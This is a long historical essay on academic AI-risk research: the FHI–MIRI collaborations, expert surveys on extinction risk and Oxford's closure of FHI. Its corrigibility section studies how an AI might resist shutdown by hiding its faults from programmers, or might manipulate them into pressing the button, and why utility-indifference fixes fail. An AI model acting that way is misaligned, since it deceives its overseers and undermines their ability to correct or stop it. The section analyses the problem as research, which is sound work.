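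Karnofsky never dismissed existential risk as a cause. He advised donors who cared about it to put their money in a fund and wait for better organisations. He later led Open Philanthropy, which became the main funder of FHI and of Russell's centre at Berkeley.

### The shutdown problem

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote a chapter called "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" for *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*. It covers much more than catastrophe. It opens with a bank whose algorithm turns down black mortgage applicants, and goes on to discuss when a machine would have moral status. The chapter put Yudkowsky, who had no degree, alongside an Oxford professor in a standard academic reference work.

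A later, more technical collaboration produced *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper on how to build a powerful AI that would let people correct it. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky worked at MIRI, and their co-author Stuart Armstrong worked at FHI. A workshop on AI and ethics at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence accepted the paper, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2014). This was modest recognition, since workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference. FHI listed the paper among its own publications.

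They called a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to shut it down or change its goals. To make the problem manageable, they considered a machine with a shutdown button and listed five requirements:

1. The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It does not try to get the button pressed.
4. Any new machines or programs it creates also obey the button.
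5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious approach is to reward the machine for its normal work if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is choosing the size of the second reward. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The machine can reduce this chance to 10% by hiding its faults, or raise it to 90% by alarming them. Either trick takes effort and lowers the value of normal work to 9. The machine's average reward is then:

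| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Hide faults | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for shutting down is too small, the machine deceives people to keep running. If it is too large, the machine frightens them into switching it off, perhaps by doing real harm. In this example, it avoids manipulating the programmers only if the reward for shutting down is between 7.75 and 10.25. The less the machine loses by manipulating them, the more closely that reward has to match the value of its normal work, which may change from day to day.

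Armstrong had proposed a way to keep them matched, called utility indifference, in an FHI report of 2010. The designers add a correction to the shutdown reward:

correction = E[normal reward, if nobody presses] − E[shutdown reward, if somebody presses]

E is the average the machine expects, given its actions so far. The correction makes both outcomes equally good on average, so the machine won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues proved that such a machine meets the first requirement and that, until it sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly as if it believed nobody ever would.

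This second result causes two problems. Suppose the machine is writing software for heavy construction equipment. It won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the equipment stop when someone presses the button, however dangerous the runaway equipment might be, because it plans as though no one will ever press it. This breaks the fourth requirement.

The other problem involves a coin toss. The machine gets 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But it could first build a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The machine considers only the cases in which the button isn't pressed, and once the arm is built, the coin has landed heads in all of them. It therefore values building the arm at 10, acting as if pressing the button could prevent tails, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

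Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might fix the coin problem. They considered the construction problem harder because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. A machine that always puts its normal goal first won't use any resources to preserve the button, while one that puts preserving the button first might spend all its time checking that it still works. They acknowledged that they had no solution.

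They also rejected two easier answers. The first was to penalise deception. A machine that still had something to gain from misleading people would look for methods that the definition of deception did not cover, and they compared the penalty to adding a refrigerator to fix a toaster that burns bread. The second was to make the machine uncertain about its goal, which Russell's group tried a year later in the off-switch game. If the programmers have made a mistake about how the machine should learn its goal, it may resist their attempts to correct it. Carey later developed a very similar objection to Berkeley's method.

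Neither interpretation would predict the direction of influence here. The main proposal came from Oxford, and its inventor was one of the co-authors, mostly from MIRI, who showed with proofs where it failed. Orseau and Armstrong then applied a related idea to learning systems in their paper on safe interruption.

Philosophers outside both organisations have since worked on the shutdown problem. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) deliberately breaks the third requirement by proposing machines whose goal is to be shut down. If such a machine escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of hurting anyone. Soares and colleagues had pointed out that it might manipulate people into pressing the button, but Goldstein considers this danger less serious than they did.

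### Staff and donors in common

After the Oxford conferences of December 2012, people from FHI and MIRI met over breakfast to discuss future plans. Sandberg's history includes a photograph of the meeting but no record of decisions, so it shows that the organisations were friendly and consulted each other, but not that they agreed on a joint strategy.

Several people worked with both MIRI and the universities. Carl Shulman, who had replied to Chalmers as a member of the Singularity Institute, later worked with Bostrom at FHI. Katja Grace worked at FHI and, according to Ough, began the project that became AI Impacts with Owain Evans and others; MIRI housed the project for several years. Paul Christiano took part in MIRI's workshops while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. Muehlhauser reported in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) that Christiano was developing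 mathematics from one of these workshops. Yudkowsky planned to describe the open problems in friendly AI as quickly as he could, possibly posting the first draft on Facebook.

Andrew Critch worked at MIRI before he joined Russell's centre. In 2017 he founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that helps university research groups, including those at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. Universities can take months to hire a programmer or approve an unusual purchase. BERI can employ the person or buy the equipment itself and make them available to the researchers. This gave the centres some of the freedom of a private organisation while their staff kept their university posts. BERI took over work that a university would normally do, but it had no say over whether a journal accepted the results.

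The donors overlapped too. Tallinn gave money to MIRI and the Cambridge centre, and he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose 2015 grants went to researchers at FHI, Berkeley and MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, the same year it paid for the launch of Russell's centre. It explained that, from what it had learned so far, successful philanthropists very often fund academic centres to build new fields. It also knew of no other donor likely to give Russell substantial support soon.

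Even Karnofsky's critique came partly from inside this network. He thanked Nick Beckstead and Cari Tuna, among others, for reading a draft. Beckstead later worked at FHI and then investigated a grant to FHI for Open Philanthropy, and Tuna and her husband supplied most of that foundation's money. Karnofsky showed that such a small group could still produce severe criticism, but agreement among its members was weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people would have been.

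### Better ideas or borrowed prestige?

Sandberg takes the favourable view. He writes that FHI "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community", citing the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. The best argument for this view is that the formal versions were easier to criticize. Gallow could calculate what an agent with random desires would do because Bostrom had listed the means that such agents were supposed to seek, whereas warnings on a mailing list were too loose for such a calculation.

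Good evidence also supports the less favourable view. The Singularity Institute had discussed gaining influence through established academics, Tallinn used a remark from an Oxford conference to defend Yudkowsky, and Price said openly that he wanted Cambridge's name to make the subject respectable. In each case, people could use a university's reputation before anyone outside the group had examined the argument.

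The university papers that are easy to check cite few forum posts, which is some evidence that the universities did not simply repeat what they read online. The corrigibility paper has eight references, none of them to a forum, though four are to work by Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Armstrong. Sandberg's history has more than 150 notes, of which three link to LessWrong, Overcoming Bias or the related Alignment Forum.

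These counts are weak evidence of what the centres owed to the forum, because by 2015 many of the forum arguments had also appeared in chapters and papers that scholars could cite instead. For example, Soares and colleagues cited Bostrom's 2012 article and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter for the claim that rational agents try to preserve their goals. A short list of forum references could mean that scholars had improved the ideas, or only that they were citing the same ideas from more respectable sources.

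The university researchers made large changes to the earlier ideas, which supports the view that the universities contributed more than prestige. By 2012 Bostrom had dropped Yudkowsky's target date and Omohundro's word "drive", and had qualified the claims about goals and means. Russell's group proposed a machine that would keep learning what people wanted, in place of the plan to prove in advance that a machine had friendly goals. Drexler questioned whether anyone needed to build a single powerful agent.

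Bostrom made smaller changes to another of Yudkowsky's ideas, "coherent extrapolated volition", which the Singularity Institute had self-published in 2004. The indirect method in *Superintelligence*, in which a machine works out what people would want on reflection, came from this idea. Bostrom credited Yudkowsky, discussed several objections and compared the proposal with alternatives, such as telling the machine to do whatever is morally right. He treated it as a serious candidate but did not claim that anyone knew how to program it.

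The idea of a rapid takeoff changed least. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated it at length on Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that one AI project might suddenly overtake the rest of the world, while Hanson argued that progress would come from many places at once. Six years later Bostrom leaned towards Yudkowsky's view, though he allowed for a slower takeoff. Many readers first met Yudkowsky's side of this unresolved blog debate in Bostrom's book, published by Oxford University Press. Unlike his two theses, this part of the book had no refereed work behind it, so the charge of borrowed prestige is largely fair here.

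## Surveys of AI researchers as evidence of expert concern

Bostrom relied on polls he had helped to run when he wrote in *Superintelligence* that human-level machine intelligence had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century. Few machine-learning researchers had refereed the early papers on AI risk, and nobody knew what most researchers in the field thought of the danger. To find out, people inside and outside the university centres have run many surveys since 2011.

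### The early polls

Sandberg and Bostrom handed out a questionnaire at FHI's Oxford conference in January 2011, and 35 people filled it in. The median respondent saw a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. The result is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed, because the respondents had all chosen to attend a conference about intelligent machines.

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups between late 2012 and May 2013, and published the results in "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion". They asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked respondents to assume such machines would exist one day, and to divide 100% probability among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad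 (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Median date for a 50% chance | Average chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| People at the Oxford AGI conferences of December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

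Across all four groups, the median date was 2040, and respondents gave on average about a one-in-three chance that the effect would be bad or extremely bad. But about two-thirds of the replies came from the first two groups. Most people who attend AGI conferences already believe that AGI is possible, and they put the chance of catastrophe three times as high as the most cited authors did. The combined figures therefore depend heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom invited. The answers from the most cited authors are more useful, though only 29 replied.

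Some people also refused to answer because of their opinions. Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and that even writing it was a waste of time.

### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He complained that Bostrom's book relied on surveys of people at a conference in Thessaloniki and members of a Greek association, without giving the response rates or question wording. Müller and Bostrom's paper gives both, but Etzioni was right that the sample was odd.

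Etzioni had run his own poll that March. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent it to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives to distinguished researchers, and 80 (41%) replied. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked the fellows when they thought people would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni added the last two figures and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

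Etzioni's sample was better than Bostrom's, and his response rate was good, but he asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Allan Dafoe, who joined FHI the following year, and Stuart Russell pointed this out in the same magazine that November, in "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". Etzioni therefore couldn't report that the fellows thought superintelligence was safe. Bostrom had never claimed that it was close, and someone can worry about a disaster that is more than 25 years away.

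Dafoe and Russell also used Müller and Bostrom's poll, in which more than half of the most cited authors who replied had given at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad. Etzioni had also complained that pessimists fail to consider the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this complaint to telling nuclear engineers who study meltdowns that they have failed to consider the benefits of cheap electricity.

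Etzioni's critics had the better argument, because the results of the two polls barely differ, even on dates. The most cited authors in the earlier poll gave a median date of 2050 for human-level machines, with superintelligence to come after that. Etzioni's 25-year cutoff fell in 2041, so a fellow who agreed with them would have chosen "more than 25 years" and been counted in the 92.5% that his article presented as unworried.

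A quarter of the fellows thought superintelligence would never happen, and Dafoe and Russell's reply does not change that result. Their evidence of concern came from 29 of the 100 people contacted. By the end of 2016, neither side had a good, large survey of AI researchers about danger.

### The AI Impacts surveys, 2016 to 2024

Dafoe was already working on a survey with Katja Grace, Owain Evans and two other colleagues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018, describes how they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at the main machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, in 2015. Of 1,634 researchers, 352 replied.

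"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers fitted a curve to the several probabilities each respondent gave, then averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 50% chance of such machines within 45 years. Respondents also assigned probabilities to different outcomes for humanity, and the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%.

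Grace repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 for AI Impacts, the project that MIRI had housed for several years. In 2022 she added direct questions about extinction. In the main one, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. This is close to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, since it includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

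| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 5% (for "extremely bad") |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the number of working addresses reached as 18,459. The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues later published the study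 in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The 2016 survey also passed peer review.

AI Impacts sent out the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the figures. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing answers from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the main extinction question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled this question with two similar ones, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

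In 2019, other researchers surveyed people from the 2016 survey again, along with new respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the new respondents gave a 50% probability of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, which is close to the results of the first two AI Impacts surveys. The 2019 respondents also seemed optimistic about AI's effect on humanity.

### One set of answers, three headlines

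The answers to the extinction question vary enormously, so the summary depends on the statistic. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities of extinction:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30 and 80%

The median is 5%, the midpoint of the two middle answers, and the mean is 14.3% (143 ÷ 10). Four of the ten answers were 10% or more. A newspaper could accurately report that the typical expert sees a 5% risk, that experts put the risk at 14% on average, or that 40% of experts see at least a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Each headline would leave readers with a different impression.

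The mean is the most fragile of the three, because one answer can change it a lot. If the researcher who said 80% had not replied, the mean of the other nine would be 7%, while the median would still be 5%. The share at or above 10% depends on the reporter's choice of threshold. Raising the threshold to 11% would reduce the share from 40% to 20%.

Medians have a different weakness. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% after a small change in opinion. If the two researchers who said 5% in the example had said 10%, the median would rise from 5% to 10%, but the mean only from 14.3% to 15.3%. Something similar may have happened in the real surveys. The median for the main question doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so it would be misleading to report that AI researchers had doubled their estimate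 of extinction risk.

### Who answers

Most of the people AI Impacts contacts do not reply, and those who do may hold different views from those who don't. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suggested that researchers unconcerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey. If 15% of the people contacted reply, and 40% of those who reply give at least a 10% chance of extinction, that group makes up 6% of everyone contacted. Without further information, the true share could be anywhere from 6%, if no one else agrees with them, to 91%, if the other 85% all do. For the fourth survey, with a response rate of 10% and a share of 51%, the range is wider, from about 5% to 95%.

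However, more information is available, much of it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote before the fourth survey came out. The invitation in 2023 said the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each to attract people who weren't particularly interested. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only about 15% of those who looked at the first pages left without answering anything, and only the third page mentioned extinction.

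Women responded to the survey at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so including more of them would have raised the figures. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers were probably keener to take part than others, but only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as among all respondents.

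This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result. It does not remove every possible bias, since a researcher might ignore the survey, as Dreyfus did, because forecasting AI seems silly. In the example with a 15% response rate, if people who see at least a 10% risk were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up 25% of those contacted instead of 40%. For them to make up only 10%, they would have to be six times as likely to reply, with 60% of them taking part against 10% of the rest. With an invitation that didn't mention risk, a twofold difference is possible but a sixfold one is hard to believe.

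Grace also argues that 15% is a normal response rate. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This is a fair defence of AI Impacts' competence, but a low response rate leaves just as much room for bias even if it is normal.

Surveys of self-selected groups suggest how large the effect of self-selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard audience's answers to a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median of 5%. The organisers think self-selection, changes to the question and more than two years of progress in AI all contributed to the gap.

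People at the leading AI companies may also be missing from the surveys because AI Impacts finds its respondents through conferences and journals, where these companies publish less than they used to. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks that the 2024 sample probably contains too few of their researchers. Nobody knows whether this raises or lowers the survey's risk estimates. In interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, notes that Palisade found the speakers through its own contacts and that safety staff were overrepresented.

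### Who asks, and who pays

The organisations behind the best-known surveys already took AI risk seriously. Sandberg, Müller and Bostrom were at FHI, and AI Impacts had support from MIRI and Open Philanthropy. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the 2023 survey with effective altruism. It also reports the criticism that attention to speculative futures distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy.

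Grace replies that AI Impacts has little reason to please its funders, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. Much of that money goes to paying respondents, and it would be strange to spend $100,000 reducing bias only to introduce more bias to please a donor. This is a convincing answer to the charge of cheating, but in giving it Grace concedes part of a milder charge, that donors who worry about extinction have made it easy to run surveys about extinction. Donors can influence which questions researchers ask, and how often newspapers have new figures to report, without influencing any of the answers.

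The critics also say that asking about extinction plants the idea in respondents' minds. Grace points out that half the respondents were asked about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey gave extinction as an example. The 2024 answers to those questions suggest that respondents could rank extinction below other dangers. Portfolio reports that 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

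### How wording moves the answers

The researchers in the 2016 survey expected machines to be able to do every *task* in 45 years, but every *occupation* only in 122. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person should also be able to do every occupation, and one would expect the two dates to be close. In the table above, they differ by 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

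AI Impacts does not claim to know why the two answers differ. One likely cause is that people answering about occupations first had to consider particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and to think of a job that machines would be among the last to take over, which brings difficult cases to mind. The question about tasks is more abstract, and people may not think of difficult cases such as plumbing. If so, it isn't obvious which answer is the better guide, and a reporter who quotes only 2042 leaves out an answer that is half a century later.

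The expected dates also shift with news about AI. Between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. AI Impacts had also started inviting authors from more venues, though it says that this made little difference to the answers about existential risk. Researchers should revise their forecasts when machines improve faster than they expected, but a change of 48 years in little over a year shows that the forecast for occupations was not very firm.

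The extinction questions have a similar problem. AI Impacts gave each person one of three versions at random. The first was the main question, the second asked about extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years, and the third asked about the same outcomes resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI. The median answers in 2023 were 5%, 5% and 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction. People could also use AI to make a virus, for example. The probability in the third question therefore can't be higher than the probability in the first, yet the median answer was twice as high.

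Psychologists know that people can find a detailed story more likely than a general one that includes it. The effect here suggests that many respondents picked a number that felt small but not negligible, rather than calculating one. Grace takes the agreement between the versions as evidence that the 5% is robust, and reasons that a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least 5% for all time. That would be true of one consistent forecaster, but it is less safe to assume of a group whose answers break the same kind of rule elsewhere.

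Tom Adamczewski has reanalysed the 2023 survey data and published his code, according to a LessWrong notice, *reanalyzing the 2023 expert survey on progress in ai*, so others can check some of the choices made in analysing it. Better statistics can show how much the forecast dates depend on the method of averaging, but not what respondents had in mind when they wrote 5%.

### Surveys by others, 2025 and 2026

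In 2025 Cian O'Donovan and colleagues published a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, about 53% larger than the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. Grace's criticism of the methods has some merit, since the response rate was 4% and O'Donovan and colleagues seem to have discarded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

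Even if the 3% is accurate, it does not contradict the other surveys, because a person can think they have a 5% chance of dying in a car accident and still name rent as their main worry. Together, the results suggest that many AI researchers accept that the danger exists but few spend much time thinking about it. The second point is easy to miss from the AI Impacts figures alone.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts what they knew about the arguments about AI risk and what they believed. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they might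 be unable to control. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued about the same difference in 2012.

Some sceptics might change their minds if they read more, but familiarity does not have to be the cause of concern, because people who find the arguments plausible go on to read about them while those who find them silly stop early.

Several surveys from 2026 define experts differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 people who had either worked for at least two years in a relevant role, such as AI governance or safety, or made at least three substantial research contributions. Some were nominated by colleagues and others volunteered. Of the 826 people whose invitations could be tracked, 20% completed the survey. Most of these respondents had thought about AI's dangers for years, unlike many of those who answered the AI Impacts surveys, but they had also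 chosen careers that depend on those dangers being real.

The publication Cybernews ran a much smaller poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half also expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run. The exact percentages don't mean much because the sample was small and a press outlet ran the poll, but the respondents showed the same mixture of hope and alarm as those in the larger surveys.

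### Whether AI researchers are experts on extinction

Someone who trains image classifiers knows a good deal about what current systems can do, but whether AI will cause human extinction also depends on what companies build in twenty years, how they test it, what governments allow, and whether a machine could defeat every attempt to stop it. Publishing at a machine-learning conference doesn't make someone an expert in most of these subjects. It doesn't reliably make them good at predicting progress in AI either, and survey respondents disagree widely about that progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve may be overrepresented in such surveys, which would make the predicted dates for AI advances too early.

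Nobody else is clearly better qualified than AI researchers to estimate the risk. People who study AI risk full time know the arguments best, but most of them took up the work because they were already worried. Historians and political scientists know more about how institutions fail but less about AI. Researchers who have barely considered the subject give the same median estimate as everyone else. This helps answer the charge of bias, but it also raises doubt about whether years of thought make people better at estimating the risk, because if they did, one might expect the two groups' answers to differ.

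The Forecasting Research Institute takes a more promising approach. It asks experts and experienced forecasters for specific predictions about AI and later checks their accuracy, according to a Bloomberg article carried by the Greek site Insider.gr. In the spring of 2026 it asked about an AI-caused global catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's people. No one could build a record of predicting extinction, and a good record on next year's benchmarks would be only a weak reason to trust a forecaster about a kind of disaster that has never happened, though it would be some reason to listen to them about next year's AI.

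Grace does not claim that the estimates are reliable. Her main defence of the surveys is that people used to say nobody who worked in AI was worried about existential risk, which, if true, would have been a good reason for the public to relax. The surveys have shown that it is false. Thousands of authors at the field's leading conferences have been surveyed since 2016, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something comparable has never been below 5%. Even if there was a large bias in who replied, a sizeable minority of the people contacted put the chance at one in ten or more. Critics can still argue that these researchers are wrong, but the surveys show that concern extends beyond a few Oxford philosophers and their friends online.

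The 5% figure deserves much less trust. An engineer who gives a bridge a 5% chance of collapsing can point to measurements of the steel that another engineer can repeat. The AI researchers had no such measurements, and surveying twice as many of them would only give a more precise average of their guesses.

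## Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute, 2020 to 2024

FHI handed out the first of these surveys in 2011. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, so the institute was shrinking by the time Grace ran her second survey in 2022. The university closed it in April 2024.

The faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, so readers should be cautious about the staff's complaints against the faculty. Former staff have less reason to exaggerate when they criticise FHI itself.

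### The freeze

The freeze began in late 2020 and, according to Ough, shocked the staff. FHI could not take on new researchers or scholars, although the faculty occasionally made exceptions after negotiation. Neither Ough nor Sandberg gives the faculty's reasons. The freeze was especially damaging because Bostrom employed people on two- or three-year contracts, so between a third and a half of them could expect their contracts to end each year.

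FHI was not short of money, since much of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million went unspent. New gifts were also hard to use. During the first wave of Covid-19, Jan Kulveit of FHI led a forecasting project that, by Sandberg's account, reached 10,000 users a day. Kulveit wanted to extend it worldwide and warn of a possible second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. The university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit wanted to spend it on outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

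FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the request was badly received. This is plausible, since a donor was asking the head of the university to loosen a faculty's control over its employees.

In 2021 Dafoe's AI governance team left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions. Leaving the university gave it control over whom it hired. In 2005 this would probably have been a mistake, because such a group would have received little attention without a university behind it.

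Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the Research Scholars Programme, resigned that August. In a letter to Bostrom, shared with the staff and some of FHI's allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that he delegated poorly and put too little effort into communicating with his staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that the institute had suffered as a result. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but "set us back administratively by about a year".

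The institute had moved that year to Trajan House, an office building on the edge of Oxford that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. Tanya Singh, who ran much of FHI's administration and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022. By then the institute had no more staff than when she arrived in 2017. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator. FHI also lost the ability to update its own website that year.

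For a few months, staff hoped for funding from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who supported effective altruism and planned to give large sums to projects concerned with the long-term future. Ough describes people from Trajan House, including some from FHI, travelling back and forth to the Bahamas that summer to meet him and his colleagues. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in the autumn of 2022, and it emerged that he had defrauded its customers. FHI lost a possible donor and, in Ough's view, some of its reputation.

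### The email of 1996

On 9 January 2023 Sandberg posted an apology from Bostrom on Twitter. Bostrom was apologising for an email he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, when he was 23. Émile Torres had found the email in the list's archive. Torres had once supported longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, but had since become a critic of it. Bostrom learned that the email was about to become public and published it himself.

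In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, Bostrom had written that black people were "more stupid than whites" and that he thought this was true. He denied that this meant he disliked black people, and used a racial slur to show how he expected others to hear the sentence. He says he apologised to the list within a day.

In 2023 Bostrom called the email disgusting and completely repudiated it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care could lead to differences in cognitive ability, but that he lacked the expertise to say whether genes also contributed to differences between groups. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and a former member told Ough that it was "insensitive". Torres and other critics treated the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism.

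The university suspended Bostrom, the institute's director, while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. His staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but according to Ough, the university would not talk to them because this was a matter for the director.

In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he went back to work. The investigation had covered his views and sincerity, not how much the affair had hurt FHI.

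### The last months

Senior staff had meanwhile been looking for ways to save FHI. They considered having Bostrom continue to direct the research while a chief executive ran everything else. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university. Staff were reluctant to leave because they still valued the connection with Oxford, despite years of complaining about it. They suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move to physics, though Ough reports no evidence of this.

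In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Because the contracts were short, the faculty could close the institute without dismissing anyone. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come about his computer. The institute closed on 16 April. It blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in a farewell statement, which Toby Ord put on its website.

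### Why Oxford closed it

Oxford has said very little about the closure. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers how best to structure its research and had decided to close FHI as a result. The spokesperson recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and said that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue it. Oxford did not present the closure as a judgment on FHI's ideas, and there is no sign that a panel examined and rejected the arguments about superintelligence, so the closure is not evidence against them.

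Bostrom reports that the university privately gave a different reason, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Sandberg agrees that the faculty was short of administrators when the large grant arrived. The shortage is a weaker explanation for the closure in 2024, when FHI was much smaller. FHI also had money that might have paid for more administrators, if the faculty had let it hire them.

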